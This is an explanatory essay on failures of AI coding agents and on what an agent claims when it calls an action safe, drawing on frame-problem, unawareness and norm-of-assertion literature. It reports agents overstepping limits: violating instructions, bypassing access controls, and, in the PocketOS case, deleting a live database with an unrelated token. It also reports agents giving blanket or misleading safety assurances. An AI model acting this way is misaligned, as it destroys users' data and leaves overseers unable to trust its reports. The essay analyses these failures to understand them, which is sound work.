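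In a larger collection of incidents, disobedience was the most common problem. *What Breaks When LLMs Code?* (Al Hasan and Biswas, 2026) began with 16,586 GitHub issues about 13 AI coding systems. Three language models narrowed these to 789 candidates, and human reviewers confirmed 547 as safety failures during ordinary use. They rated 326 of these as high or critical in severity. The agent violated an explicit instruction or constraint in 40.4% of the incidents, destroyed something in 24.5%, and got around an access control in 18.3%. One incident could fall into several categories.

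Two of the causes involve missing knowledge. In 24.5% of the incidents, the agent configured a tool or service from what it had learned in training, without checking the actual environment. In 19.2%, it failed to retrieve the real state of the system. For example, one agent relied on an eight-day-old notes file and proposed rebuilding a feature that already worked. The most common cause, in 44.6% of the incidents, was that the agent gave the user's constraints too little weight. The causes overlap, so adding the two figures for missing knowledge could count some incidents twice. The causes were also inferred from outside, because public complaints rarely include a record of the agent's internal steps.

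One of the 547 cases closely resembles the $864 download bill. A developer asked Claude Code to set up services on Azure, Microsoft's cloud, for a 35 MB development dataset. The agent didn't check the size of the data, the prices or what the developer already had. It chose an enterprise-grade database at $375 a month, duplicated other services, and gave no warning. The developer found out six months later from a $2,400 bill, for a setup that should have cost about $30. This may be another case of an agent not using what it knows, since a language model can usually explain that enterprise databases are expensive.

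Al Hasan and Biswas found only two cases of this type. Agents may rarely buy more than they need, or cases may go unnoticed. This one took six months to surface, and many people who get a high cloud bill may never connect it with an agent.

The main bias in public reports is that a harm appears in them only if somebody notices it, traces it to the agent, and takes the trouble to write about it. In the reports that Zhong and colleagues studied, where the timing was clear, 83% of users noticed the harm immediately and 10% noticed later. Suppose that a harm that surfaces late is only a tenth as likely to be publicly reported as one noticed immediately. The 10 late reports in every 100 would then represent as many harms as 100 immediate reports, so late harms would outnumber immediate ones. The factor of ten is a guess, but any factor above about 8.3 would give the same result. In the shared-server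 case, the person who used the agent never sees the bill, so a report would be especially unlikely.

Reports also don't measure how often agents fail. Al Hasan and Biswas warn that their percentages show how reported incidents are distributed, not how likely a task is to fail. Claude Code accounts for 97 of the 290 reports in the other study, which could be due to its faults or just its number of users.

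### The PocketOS deletion

The best-documented incident is the deletion of the live database of PocketOS, which makes software that car-rental firms use for reservations, payments and vehicle tracking. The AI Incident Database's *PocketOS Production Database Was Reportedly Deleted by Cursor AI Agent* (2026) dates the deletion to April 24, 2026. The company's founder, Jer Crane, described it on X the next day in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*.

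The agent was the coding tool Cursor, running Claude Opus 4.6. During a routine job in PocketOS's staging environment, a separate copy of the system for testing, it found that some login credentials didn't match. It decided to fix this by deleting a volume, a unit of storage at Railway, the company that hosts PocketOS's systems. It used an access token that it found in a file unrelated to its task. Crane had created the token to manage web domains and didn't know that it also allowed deletions. The agent sent a single request, which Railway's system carried out without requiring confirmation. The volume held the live database, and deleting it took nine seconds, according to Crane.

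When Crane asked for an explanation, the agent wrote that it had guessed the deletion "would be scoped to staging only", and that it hadn't checked whether the live system used the same volume or read Railway's documentation. If this is accurate, the agent's model included the volume and the deletion but not the link between that volume and the rental firms' bookings.

Crane also writes that Railway kept a volume's backups in the volume itself and warned in its documentation that wiping the volume would delete them. The agent's explanation, as Crane quotes it, doesn't mention backups. So there is published evidence that the agent made a wrong assumption about the volume, but none that it had any belief about the backups.

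The people involved had incomplete models too. Crane believed that the newest recoverable backup was three months old, and restored the system from it. On Saturday morning, people arrived to pick up cars, and the rental firms had no record of their bookings. Crane spent the day helping the firms reconstruct the bookings from payment histories, calendars and confirmation emails. Some of PocketOS's newer clients were missing from the restored database, though the separate payment service was still billing them.

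The missing data still existed. According to Railway's side of the story in Abdelwahab's *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, the company also keeps copies at another site in case of disaster, and the deletion had made the ordinary backups look unavailable in Railway's interface. Leib (2026), in *'Rogue' AI agent from Cursor goes haywire, deletes company's entire database*, reported for ABC News that Railway restored the data within 30 minutes of its chief executive contacting Crane. Crane's first post came before this recovery, so accounts that rely only on that post wrongly describe the loss as permanent.

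Crane and Railway also disagree about the token. Crane says every Railway token gives full control. Abdelwahab says narrower ones were available, but concedes that the token creation process made the broadest kind easiest to choose. Both have an interest in the answer because it affects who was to blame.

The agent's explanation also deserves caution, because the agent wrote it after the damage, when someone asked why it had happened. A language model can produce a plausible reason that played no part in its decision, so a record of what the agent wrote before the deletion would be better evidence. Still, the mistake it described is believable. In July, Antipov (2026) reported in *«База данных уничтожена. Виноват я»* (Russian for "The database is destroyed. It's my fault") that a newer model, Claude Opus 5, had mistaken a live database for a test one and destroyed it. In that case, backups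 saved only part of the data.

The agent at PocketOS missed the effects of its action and also broke its standing rules, which prohibited destructive commands unless the user explicitly requested them. Nobody had asked it to delete anything. Even if the volume had held only test data, deleting it would have broken the rules, but the rental firms would still have had their bookings on Saturday morning.

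## Whether an agent can know that it is overlooking something

An agent's list of possible effects has no natural end. Researchers ran into this problem in the 1960s, when they tried to write down in logic what a machine would need to know to act. McCarthy and Hayes (1969), in *Some Philosophical Problems from the Standpoint of Artificial Intelligence*, wanted a program that would choose a strategy by proving that the strategy achieves its goal. Such a program turned out to need rules for what each action changes and also for what it leaves unchanged.

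The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Frame Problem* gives an example with two rules: painting an object changes its color, and moving it changes its position. A robot paints a block blue and then moves it to the garden. The rules imply that the block is in the garden but not that it is still blue, because neither rules out that moving a block changes its color. The programmer has to add a rule that moving an object does not change its color, called a frame axiom, and similar rules for nearly every other pairing of an action with a property. With 100 actions and 1,000 properties, that makes almost 100,000 rules. The frame problem is how to reach the same conclusions without writing all of these rules.

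The usual solution is to assume that an action leaves a property unchanged unless there is evidence otherwise. This default is called the common sense law of inertia. Classical logic can't express a default with open-ended exceptions, because adding a fact never removes a conclusion. Researchers have built other logics that can, and the encyclopedia describes the technical problem as more or less solved.

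But the default also hides effects that the agent's model leaves out, because the agent assumes "no change" wherever it lacks knowledge. The agent in the shared-server case had no evidence that deleting the folder would affect anyone's cloud bill, so it had no reason to expect a different bill.

### Indirect effects and hidden conditions

The ramification problem is how to represent an action's indirect effects. Daniel Dennett's *Cognitive Wheels* (1984), an essay on the frame problem, illustrates it with a robot called R1, whose spare battery is on a wagon in a room with a time bomb. R1 pulls the wagon out of the room to save the battery. R1 knows that the bomb is also on the wagon, but it does not work out that pulling the wagon out will bring the bomb too.

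The designers then build a robot that deduces the side effects of its plans. The bomb goes off just after the robot proves that pulling the wagon won't change the color of the walls. Their next robot sorts implications into relevant and irrelevant ones, and the bomb explodes while the robot is still listing the thousands it should ignore.

Most early AI programs avoided this paralysis by updating only the facts that an action directly concerned. The encyclopedia's example is a robot that takes a cup from a cupboard and updates its record of where the cup is. If a spoon was in the cup, the robot's record of the spoon's location is now wrong.

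The qualification problem concerns the conditions an action needs to work. John McCarthy's example was crossing a river in a rowboat. The boat needs oars and rowlocks, which must be unbroken and fit each other, and however long the list grows, someone can think of another condition. Deleting a folder frees disk space only if no running program is holding the files open and no snapshot of the disk preserves them. The claim that deleting a cache does no harm depends on a similar list. The original files must still exist, they must be easy to fetch again, and nobody else can be relying on the copy.

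Language models have learned from text which consequences people usually mention, rather than working from a list of frame axioms. This helps them identify relevant consequences, though the car-wash tests showed how unreliable it can be. An agent still can't tell from this when it has considered enough consequences. According to the encyclopedia, philosophers still have no account of how a robot could establish that it had revised every belief its action made false.

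### From "I found none" to "there is none"

Agents usually stop looking when a search comes back empty. What they may conclude from this depends on the closed-world assumption, which treats any statement that isn't on record as false. People often rely on this assumption. If an airline's timetable shows no Sunday flight to Oslo, they can conclude that there isn't one, because the airline lists all its flights.

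The server agent reasoned in the same way:

1. The search of our repository found no program that reads the folder.
2. Every program that reads the folder appears in our repository.
3. So no program reads the folder.

The conclusion depends on the second premise, which the agent neither stated nor checked. That premise might hold for a folder on one developer's laptop, but it was false on the shared server.

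Without the closed-world assumption, an empty search can still count as evidence. Suppose there is a 10% chance that one of the team's own programs reads the folder, and the search would find such a program 60% of the time. An empty result lowers the chance to

(0.10 × 0.40) / (0.10 × 0.40 + 0.90) ≈ 4.3%.

The same search could not have found the other team's job, so its empty result does not change the probability that such a job exists.

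### Uncertainty and unawareness

An agent that sees a 5% chance that another team uses the folder is uncertain. The server agent was unaware of the possibility and never assigned it a probability. *Unawareness*, a survey of the field by Schipper (2014), describes unawareness as a lack of conception rather than a lack of information. Under what economists call risk, a decision maker can list the relevant possibilities and give each a probability. Under ambiguity, the list is complete but the probabilities are hard to settle. Under unawareness, the list itself is incomplete. One model in the survey treats awareness as the set of questions an agent has in mind, and the server agent's set didn't include "does another team's job read this folder?"

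Being unaware of a possibility also differs from assigning it a probability of zero. If someone asks about the job, an agent that has ruled it out will answer "no", but an unaware agent may change its whole assessment, even though the question contains no evidence.

*Standard State Space Models of Unawareness (Extended Abstract)* (Fritz and Lederman, 2016) separates three senses of "aware": attending to something, having the concepts needed to think of it, and being able to process it. Its example of inattention is the police inspector in a Sherlock Holmes story who understands dogs and silence but doesn't notice that a dog did nothing in the night. A language model has concepts for almost anything that people write about, so its unawareness will mostly be inattention too. A general question can therefore sometimes help, as with the agent that never considered data-transfer charges.

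The computer scientists Ronald Fagin and Joseph Halpern made awareness part of a formal logic. In Fagin and Halpern's *Belief, Awareness, and Limited Reasoning* (1985), an agent has to be aware of a concept before it can have beliefs about it. Halpern and Rêgo, in *Reasoning About Knowledge of Unawareness*, set out the later standard version. At each possible state of the world, the model specifies which states the agent considers possible and which sentences it is aware of. For any sentence p,

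- Kp (implicit knowledge) holds if p is true in every state that the agent considers possible;
- Ap (awareness) holds if p is among the sentences that the agent is aware of;
- Xp (explicit knowledge) holds if both Kp and Ap hold.

The agent that never thought about the download bill had everything it needed to work it out. The bill therefore appears in every state that the agent considers possible, so the agent knows about it implicitly but not explicitly. The original agent lacked even implicit knowledge, because everything it had seen was consistent with a world without the job.

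Schipper finds implicit knowledge hard to interpret. By its definition, Isaac Newton could have said that he knew the theory of relativity but wasn't aware of it. Economists care about knowledge that can guide a choice, and that knowledge has to be explicit.

### The 1998 theorem

Most economic models of knowledge use a set Ω of possible states, with no separate list of sentences that an agent is aware of. An event E is the set of states in which something is true, and ¬E is the set of all other states. K(E) is the set of states in which the agent knows E, and U(E) is the set in which it is unaware of E. Dekel, Lipman and Rustichini (1998) showed in *Standard State-Space Models Preclude Unawareness* that such a model cannot represent an agent that is unaware of some things and aware of others.

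They started from three axioms about unawareness.

- *Plausibility*: U(E) ⊆ ¬K(E) ∩ ¬K(¬K(E)). An agent that is unaware of an event doesn't know that it has happened, and doesn't know that it doesn't know.
- *KU introspection*: K(U(E)) = ∅. An agent never knows that it is unaware of a specific event.
- *AU introspection*: U(E) ⊆ U(U(E)). An agent that is unaware of an event is also unaware of being unaware of it.

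A fourth axiom, *necessitation* (K(Ω) = Ω), requires the agent always to know whatever is true in every state, such as "either a job reads this folder or no job does".

Schipper gives the derivation in one chain:

U(E) ⊆ U(U(E)), by AU introspection
⊆ ¬K(¬K(U(E))), by plausibility, applied to the event U(E)
= ¬K(Ω), by KU introspection, since K(U(E)) is empty and its complement is Ω
= ∅, by necessitation.

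So there is no state in which the agent is unaware of anything. Dekel and colleagues also tried replacing necessitation with monotonicity, the rule that an agent that knows E knows everything E implies. But under that rule, an agent that is unaware of even one thing knows nothing.

They trace the problem to the two roles that states play in a standard model. A state is both the analyst's description of how the world might be and the agent's own. If the server agent's states already specify whether the weekly job exists, the agent has in effect thought of the job.

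An obvious response is to give up AU introspection, the axiom that Dekel and colleagues identify as the main source of conflict with standard models. In their example, Dr. Watson would hear a dog bark if a man broke in and a cat howl if a dog did. He hears neither and fails to conclude that nobody came. Without the axiom, a standard model can represent him as unaware of the possibility of a human intruder, but it must then represent him as aware that he is unaware of that possibility, and it is hard to see how anyone could be in this position.

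Fritz and Lederman accept the axioms but deny that they must hold in every state of the model. Some states represent situations that the analyst wants to describe. Others only specify what the agent considers possible, and these can be peculiar. For example, a model of someone who doubts a colleague's rationality has to include states in which the colleague is irrational. Fritz and Lederman then argue that KU introspection has to fail in some state. By the other two axioms, an agent that is unaware of E doesn't know that it doesn't know that it is unaware of E. Models normally represent an agent as not knowing q by including a state it considers possible in which q is false. Here, that is a state in which the agent knows that it is unaware of E, contrary to KU introspection. Fritz and Lederman give a three-state model in which all the axioms hold at the real state and the agent is still unaware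 of something.

This is a good reply to the original theorem, but it doesn't rescue every notion of awareness, as Fritz and Lederman show with another impossibility result. Suppose being aware of "E and F" requires being aware of E and of F separately, and being aware of "not E" requires being aware of E. Then, in a standard model, an agent that is aware of anything is aware of everything, even if these rules hold only at the real state. Fritz and Lederman think two of their three kinds of awareness don't obey the rule about "and", so a standard model may still suit those two. *Revisiting the state-space model of unawareness* (Rathke, 2024) also keeps the standard states and proposes a different definition of knowledge.

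### Several vocabularies in place of one

In *Interactive Unawareness*, Heifetz, Meier and Schipper (2004) replace the single set of states with many sets, called spaces, which differ in what their states can describe. The spaces form a lattice, an ordering in which any two spaces have a smallest space that can describe everything either of them can, and a largest space that describes only what both can.

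In the shared-server case, let r be "our repository uses the folder" and j be "another team's job reads the folder". There are four state spaces, one that describes both facts, one that describes only r, one that describes only j, and one that describes neither. A projection maps a state to a space that describes fewer facts by removing the facts that space leaves out. The true state is (not r, j), which becomes (not r) in the space that describes only r.

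The states the agent considers possible all lie in the space for r alone. It has searched the repository, so it considers only (not r) possible. In that state j is neither true nor false, because j can't be expressed in that space. The agent therefore doesn't know j, and it doesn't know that it doesn't know j, which is how Heifetz and colleagues define unawareness. A projection loses information much as the map φ did, but it also shows that a whole question has been lost, not just its answer.

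The steps of the 1998 derivation still hold in the lattice, but they no longer end in the empty set. The negation of an event now contains only states that can describe the event and in which it fails. Negating the impossible event K(U(E)) thus gives the states that can describe E, which we can call D(E), instead of all states. In this structure, an agent knows D(E) exactly when it is aware of E. The chain becomes

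U(E) ⊆ ¬K(D(E)) = U(E),

which is true and harmless. All three axioms about unawareness survive. The agent loses only the knowledge of trivial truths about things it has never thought of, such as "either another team's job reads this folder or it doesn't".

Because each party's possible states can lie in a different space, one party can also know what another has overlooked. In the paper's example, the owner of a firm knows that the buyer has overlooked a possible lawsuit, and the buyer knows that the owner has overlooked a possible innovation. Similarly, an engineer on the other team could know that the server agent has overlooked the job, and could tell the agent about it if asked.

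### Knowing that something is missing, but not what

Under KU introspection, an agent can't know that it is unaware of the weekly job in particular, but it can still know that it is unaware of something. Halpern and Rêgo give the example of a family doctor who refers a patient to a cancer specialist. The doctor knows that the specialist is aware of possible treatments that the doctor has never thought of, but can't name them without already being aware of them.

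To express this, Halpern and Rêgo added "there exists" to Fagin and Halpern's logic. Two formulas that look alike then come apart:

- X(∃x ¬Ax): the agent explicitly knows that there is something it is unaware of.
- ∃x X(¬Ax): there is some particular thing that the agent explicitly knows it is unaware of.

An agent can know that there is something it is unaware of (the formula with X in front). But there can't be a specific thing that the agent knows it is unaware of (the formula with ∃ in front), on the usual assumption that being aware of a sentence requires being aware of everything in it.

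Their logic could represent an agent that knows its awareness is complete, or one that knows it is incomplete, but not one that is unsure. This is because it assumed that every possible world used the same language and that the agent was aware of the same sentences in every world it considered possible. Those sentences either cover the whole language or they don't, and since the answer is the same in all those worlds, the agent knows which is true. *Reasoning About Knowledge of Unawareness Revisited* (Halpern and Rêgo, 2009) fixes this by letting the language differ from world to world. The server agent can then consider it possible that its vocabulary covers everything that runs on the server, and also possible that the server runs a program it has no word for.

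So an agent can coherently believe "there may be effects I haven't thought of", though the logic doesn't give it a reason to. The doctor's reason is that specialists have years of extra training, and the server agent's would be that other teams use the machine.

### Changing probabilities after a discovery

If the agent does find out about the job before deleting the folder, it has to add a new outcome to the possibilities it considers. Bayes' rule doesn't cover this, because it describes how to update beliefs when evidence rules out possibilities the agent was already considering.

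*Reverse Bayesianism* (Karni and Vierø, 2010) describes how the set of states an agent can conceive of grows when it discovers a new outcome. In this framework, a state assigns one outcome to every available act. If the agent can delete the folder or leave it, and recognizes two outcomes ("room on the disk" and "disk still full"), there are 2² = 4 conceivable states. Discovering a third outcome, "room on the disk and a bill for another team", raises the number to 3² = 9.

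Their axioms imply that the new possibilities take probability from the old ones in proportion. *Unforeseen Evidence* (2019) writes the rule as a ratio. For any two events E and F that the agent was already aware of,

π₁(E) / π₁(F) = π₀(E) / π₀(F),

where π₀ gives the probabilities before the discovery and π₁ those after it. Suppose the agent comes to think that the new outcome has a 5% chance. It multiplies each of its old probabilities by 0.95.

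| Outcome of deleting the folder | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing breaks | 90% | 85.5% |
| One of our own programs slowly rebuilds the files | 8% | 7.6% |
| One of our own programs fails | 2% | 1.9% |
| Another team gets a download bill | not considered | 5% |

"Nothing breaks" is still 45 times as likely as "one of our own programs fails". If the agent then learns that the other team's downloads are free, it can remove the last row and divide the others by 0.95. This is ordinary Bayesian updating, and it restores the original numbers. Adding the row does the reverse, which is why Karni and Vierø call it "reverse" Bayesianism.

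The rule also applies when an agent knew about an act and an outcome but thought the act could never lead to the outcome. Karni and Vierø's example comes from the French attempt to build the Panama Canal. Doctors stood the legs of hospital beds in bowls of water to keep ants out, and mosquitoes carrying yellow fever bred in the water. The doctors knew about the bowls and the fever but saw no connection. Bayes' rule can't raise a probability from zero, because it only multiplies the existing probability, so an agent that discovers the connection also has to take probability from the old possibilities.

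Reverse Bayesianism doesn't provide the 5%. The ratios should also sometimes change, because *Unforeseen Evidence* points out that becoming aware of something can itself be informative. When the server agent discovers a reader outside its repository, it also learns that its search was a poor guide to who uses the folder. Its own team may have scripts elsewhere too, so "one of our own programs fails" should become more probable relative to "nothing breaks".

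### What the warning is worth

The original form of reverse Bayesianism applies only after a discovery. *Predicting the Unpredictable under Subjective Expected Utility* (2024) notes that this form left out beliefs about becoming aware of something new, which later work added. Karni and Vierø (2016) model decision makers who expect to discover consequences that they can't yet imagine, and who assign a probability and a value to that prospect.

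*Unintended Consequences* (2026) gives each action a its own believed chance of a surprising outcome, ξ(a). If v* is the value that the agent assigns to unknown outcomes, the action is worth

V(a) = ξ(a) × v* + (1 − ξ(a)) × (expected value over the known outcomes).

Under this formula, a general warning about surprises may not change which action the agent prefers. Suppose the server agent can delete the cache folder, which is worth 100 points on the outcomes it knows about, or spend longer clearing out its own team's old logs, which is worth 90. It assigns −500 to a surprise. If every action has a 5% chance of a surprise, deleting the folder is worth 70 and clearing the logs 60.5, so the agent still prefers to delete the folder. The same holds for any common value of ξ below 1, because an equal chance of a surprise lowers both values without changing their order. The warning could still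 affect whether the agent acts at all, if doing nothing carries less risk.

If the agent has reason to think that surprises are less likely with its own logs, say 1%, clearing them is worth 84.1 and becomes the better choice. That reason has to come from something the agent can observe, such as that other teams can read the cache folder but only its own team reads the logs. Past surprises are also evidence. *When a Reinforcement Learning Agent Encounters Unknown Unknowns* (2025) notes that encountering something completely unforeseen is a clear sign that the agent misunderstands its environment, and *Unintended Consequences* includes a rule for revising ξ after each outcome.

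An agent on any real machine can therefore know, and truthfully say, "there may be effects I haven't thought of". But it could say the same about renaming a file, so the warning doesn't help the user decide which actions to worry about. A more specific warning, such as "Other teams can read this folder, and I can't see their jobs", gives the user a reason to check before this particular deletion.

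## What an agent claims when it says an action is safe

To call an action safe is to deny that it had any harmful effect. "This was safe" is therefore a generalization, even though it doesn't contain the word "every":

for every effect e in D, if the action caused e, then e is not harmful.

The domain, D, is the set of effects that count when an agent says an action is safe. A single harmful effect in D makes that claim false. If D includes other teams' cloud bills, the $864 download made the claim false.

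People also use "safe" to mean that the risk was low. A flight can be safe in this sense even if turbulence breaks a passenger's arm. This sense involves the same generalization, because the chance of some harm depends on every way harm could arise. An agent that has looked only for the harms its model represents has estimated only part of that chance.

The server agent believed what it wrote, but it was wrong. Whether it should have made the claim depends on what entitles a speaker to state something without qualification. Philosophers call a rule for when a speaker may do this a norm of assertion, and they disagree about which norm is correct.

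### Truth, belief, reasonable belief or knowledge

The main candidates give different verdicts on the server agent's report.

| You may state something flatly only if... | Did "this was safe" comply? |
|---|---|
| it is true | No, because the deletion led to the bill |
| you believe it | Yes |
| it is reasonable for you to believe it | Probably not, because other teams used the server and the search covered only one team's code |
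| you know it | No, because nobody can know something false |

Much of the recent debate concerns the knowledge rule, which Timothy Williamson defends. Williamson's *Knowing and asserting* compares assertion to a game, an activity defined by its rules. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Knowledge Norms*, Williamson thinks someone who asserts without knowing lacks the authority to assert, like someone who gives an order without the necessary rank.

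One argument for the rule comes from lotteries. Suppose someone tells you before the draw that your ticket will lose, based only on the long odds. Many people find this remark improper, however many tickets there are. If a high probability were enough for assertion, a big enough lottery would make the remark acceptable. Williamson's explanation is that the speaker doesn't know that the ticket will lose. An agent would be in a similar position if it called a deletion safe only because 999 in 1,000 such deletions do no harm.

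Another argument starts from the question "How do you know?", which people can ask after most flat statements. The speaker can't dismiss the question by replying "I never said I knew", and answering "well, I think so" replaces the original statement with a weaker one. If a user asked the server agent this question, its best answer would be that it had searched its own team's repository, and that search supports a much weaker claim than "safe".

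The philosopher G. E. Moore noticed that "Dogs bark, but I don't know that they do" sounds absurd, although it could be true. According to the knowledge rule, the speaker presents themselves as knowing that dogs bark and then denies it. "The deletion was safe, but I don't know whether it was" sounds absurd in the same way.

John Turri favors a knowledge rule but sees nothing wrong with telling people that they will lose a lottery, so *The Express Knowledge Account* leaves lotteries out of the case for the rule.

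Lackey (2007), in *Norms of Assertion*, rejects the knowledge rule and requires only that it be reasonable for the speaker to believe the statement. Some of her counterexamples are "selfless" assertions. For instance, a creationist schoolteacher tells her class that humans evolved because she recognizes that the evidence supports it. She doesn't believe what she says, so she doesn't know it, yet she seems to do nothing wrong. Lackey's rule is easier to apply to AI systems, because one can ask what an agent's evidence supports without first settling whether a language model has beliefs.

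The two rules differ in cases of bad luck. Suppose the server agent had searched every team's code, listed the scheduled jobs and asked in the company's chat channel, but had missed the weekly job because an engineer was running it from a personal laptop. Under Lackey's rule, "this was safe" would have been proper to write. Williamson would say that the agent broke the rule but had an excuse, because it reasonably believed it knew this. Critics object that this reply creates two senses of "proper". Either way, the other team still pays the bill, and the agent's developers have little to correct.

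### The argument against blanket assurances

A blanket assurance is a claim that an action is safe, with no stated limit on which effects it covers. With the knowledge rule, one can argue against such claims in four steps:

1. An agent should assert only what it knows.
2. "This action is safe" covers every harmful effect that matters, including those the agent doesn't represent.
3. The agent doesn't know that there is no unrepresented harmful effect.
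4. So the agent should not assert "this action is safe".

The argument also relies on an unstated principle, that someone who knows a thing also knows what it implies. If the agent knew that the deletion was safe, it would have to know that there was no hidden harm. The philosopher Fred Dretske denied this principle, holding that you can know that you have hands without knowing that you aren't a handless being deceived by a demon, even though the first implies the second. Lewis (1996), in *Elusive knowledge*, keeps the principle and explains the example by arguing that mentioning the demon raises the standard for "know" halfway through the argument. On either view, the principle is hard to give up here, because the absence of hidden harm is part of what "safe" means. Someone who says "I know it was safe, but it may have hurt someone I haven't thought of" sounds as if they are taking back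 the claim to know.

### Does a speaker have to know?

In *Assertion is Weak*, Mandelkern and Dorst (2021) reject the knowledge rule because people constantly state things they consider only fairly likely. In one example, Liam thinks there is a 55% chance that John will bring Indian food to dinner. When Mark asks what John will bring, Liam can naturally answer, "He'll bring Indian." Even a 25% chance can be enough. If Claire holds 500 of 2,000 lottery tickets and 1,500 coworkers hold one each, "It'll be Claire" is a natural answer to "Who do you think will win?"

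Mandelkern and Dorst also reinterpret the evidence for the knowledge rule. If Liam admits that he doesn't know, and then offers "He'll get Indian" when Mark presses him for an opinion, it would be bizarre for Mark to ask how he knows. So the question suits only some assertions. Moore's sentence "Miriam lost, but I don't know that she lost" sounds bad, but so does "Miriam lost, but I wouldn't bet my life that she lost". If a norm of assertion explained this too, people could state only what they would bet their lives on. Mandelkern and Dorst suggest instead that speakers have to act as if they were certain while making a statement, though they admit that they can't explain why this convention exists.

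Their own theory is that speakers weigh accuracy against informativeness differently depending on the situation. A shopper who asks a grocery clerk where to find the butternut squash just wants a helpful pointer, while a witness under oath should be much more careful about accuracy.

An agent's safety report is more like the witness's testimony than the clerk's answer. The shopper will soon find out whether the squash is where the clerk said, but the person who used the server agent may never learn about the bill. That person also assumes the report is based on checks. Mandelkern and Dorst accept that people should sometimes say only what they know, so they could accept a knowledge requirement for reports that people rely on instead of checking for themselves. Their examples do show that the requirement doesn't apply to everything people say. If a user asks an agent for its gut feeling about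 a folder, "it's safe to delete" may be a good answer even if the agent doesn't know.

### Which effects does "safe" cover?

Lewis illustrates a restricted domain with a person in a bar who says that every glass is empty, so it's time for another round. The person means only the glasses on the table. Stanley and Szabó argue in *On Quantifier Domain Restriction* (2000) that such restrictions are part of the sentence's meaning. In their theory, nouns have a hidden "domain index", a slot that context fills, which here limits "glass" to the glasses on the table.

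If "safe" makes a general claim about an action's effects, context may also limit which effects it covers. In a session about one team's code, "this was safe" might mean only that the deletion didn't break that code. The server agent's report would then have been true, and a reader who took "safe" to rule out every harmful effect would have misread it.

When an agent says an action is safe, it is unclear whose idea of the context determines what "safe" covers. The people in the bar can see the same glasses, but the agent and the user have different models of the server, and neither can see the other's.

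If "safe" covered only the effects that an agent's model represents, the agent could make more of its assurances true by representing fewer effects. The user, who can't inspect the model, would also be unable to tell what an assurance covered.

Suppose instead that the domain contains only what both parties openly take for granted, which philosophers call the common ground. This works if the user has said "I only care whether our build still runs". In the server case, nobody had said anything like that, so the user had no indication that "safe" applied to only one repository.

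A third possibility is that the user's concerns set the domain. The user doesn't know about the weekly job either, but people can specify a domain by kind of harm. "Anything that costs the company money" includes the download bill even if nobody in the conversation has thought of it.

The third answer seems best, as long as the agent can reasonably recognize what the user cares about. Someone who asks for space on a shared machine presumably doesn't want to break a colleague's work, and an agent that means something narrower by "safe" can say so. If it uses the narrower meaning without telling the user, its claim may be true, but they don't get the information they wanted.

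### Possibilities that an agent may ignore

Nobody can rule out every way of being wrong. A driver who has parked around the corner can't rule out that a thief has since taken the car, yet most people would say the driver knows where it is. If knowledge required ruling out every possible error, an agent couldn't even report that a folder was gone. So perhaps a careful agent can know in the same ordinary way that an action was harmless.

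Lewis offers a detailed account of what such knowledge requires. You know something if your evidence eliminates every possibility in which it is false, "except for those possibilities that we are properly ignoring". Several of his rules for what people may ignore bear on the server:

- *Actuality*: nobody may properly ignore what is actually the case.
- *Belief*: you may not ignore a possibility that you believe, or ought to believe, to a high enough degree. When a mistake would be disastrous, even a low degree may be high enough.
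- *Resemblance*: if you may not ignore one possibility, you may not ignore others that are strikingly like it.
- *Attention*: if you are thinking about a possibility, you aren't ignoring it.

Other rules are permissive. For example, people may normally presume that their memory works and that a sample is representative.

The rule of actuality settles the original case, because the weekly job existed. A harder case is a twin server where nobody else used the folder, so "this was safe" was true. Lewis describes a traveler in a region full of fake barns who happens to look at one of the few real ones. The traveler doesn't know that it is a barn, because the possibility of seeing a fake is too similar to the actual situation to ignore. If half the folders on the twin server had readers in other teams, the agent likewise didn't know that its action was safe and was right only by luck. The rule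 of belief leads to the same conclusion, because an agent on a shared machine should give some credence to the possibility of other users.

Suppose that an agent deletes a scratch file that it created a minute earlier in a private workspace that no other program can reach. It can know that the deletion was safe without considering other teams. On a shared server, an agent can't know that there is no hidden harm, but this limit doesn't apply everywhere, so it isn't a reason to never call an action "safe".

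Lewis accepts an awkward consequence of his account, that someone who is good at thinking of far-fetched possibilities can know less because he ignores fewer of them: "He would have known more, had he been less imaginative." Similarly, an agent with a cruder environment model might seem to know that more of its actions were safe. The rule of belief limits this problem, because it also forbids ignoring possibilities that the agent should have taken seriously but didn't.

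The rule of attention matters once the user starts asking questions. Lewis calls knowledge that rests on ignoring alone "unclaimable", because you can't mention a possibility and still ignore it. If the user asks "What about the other teams?", an agent that hasn't looked can no longer claim to know that the action is safe. After a look around the study, Lewis may know that his cat, Possum, isn't there. If he also checks the closed desk drawers, he knows it better, because his knowledge is more likely to survive when someone brings up the drawers. Similarly, an agent's knowledge is more likely to survive the user's questions if the agent has listed the machine's scheduled jobs.

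### Thousands of assurances

Even if an agent has good grounds for each assurance it gives, it may not have good grounds for claiming that they are all true. The preface paradox describes a writer who believes every statement in their book but says in the preface that it surely contains mistakes. Each of these beliefs seems reasonable, but they can't all be true.

Mandelkern and Dorst give a numerical version. Ninety-eight people have accepted an invitation to a gala, and each has an independent 1% chance of not coming. The host can be confident about each guest, but the chance that all 98 come is only

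0.99⁹⁸ ≈ 37%.

If each of an agent's deletions has an independent 99.9% chance of being harmless, the chance that 1,000 deletions are all harmless is about 37%. For 5,000 deletions, it is under 1%. A user who stops checking because the agent reports each deletion as safe is relying on every one of those reports being correct.

Mistakes caused by a gap in an environment model are unlikely to be independent. Suppose that 1% of servers run jobs that the agent can't see, and that one in ten deletions on those servers does harm. The average rate is one harmful deletion in 1,000. But an agent that makes 1,000 deletions on a single server has about a 99% chance of doing no harm and a 1% chance of doing harm about 100 times. A long run of harmless deletions on one server is therefore weak evidence about the next server.

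An agent that called all 1,000 deletions safe when one was harmful broke the knowledge rule at least once by asserting something it didn't know, although it may be unable to tell which assertion broke the rule. It can still truthfully say that some of its assurances are probably wrong, which helps someone decide how many deletions to audit.

### True statements that mislead

An agent can also give a false assurance without using the word "safe". Suppose a user asks whether a change to a billing program is safe to release, and the agent replies "All tests pass". The reply is true, but the change breaks refunds, which none of the tests cover.

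The philosopher Paul Grice explained how people get from what a speaker says to what the speaker suggests, which Grice called an implicature. Grice assumed that people in a conversation cooperate, and described this cooperation with four maxims. Almotahari (2025), in *Cooperative Speech, Semantic Competence, and AI*, sums them up as being informative (Quantity), speaking knowledgeably (Quality), being relevant (Relation) and being clear (Manner). The user can reason as follows:

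1. I asked about safety, and the agent answered with a fact about tests.
2. The answer is supposed to be relevant, so passing the tests must be a good reason to think the change is safe.
3. The answer is supposed to be informative enough, so the agent would have mentioned any important gap in the tests.
4. So the change is safe.

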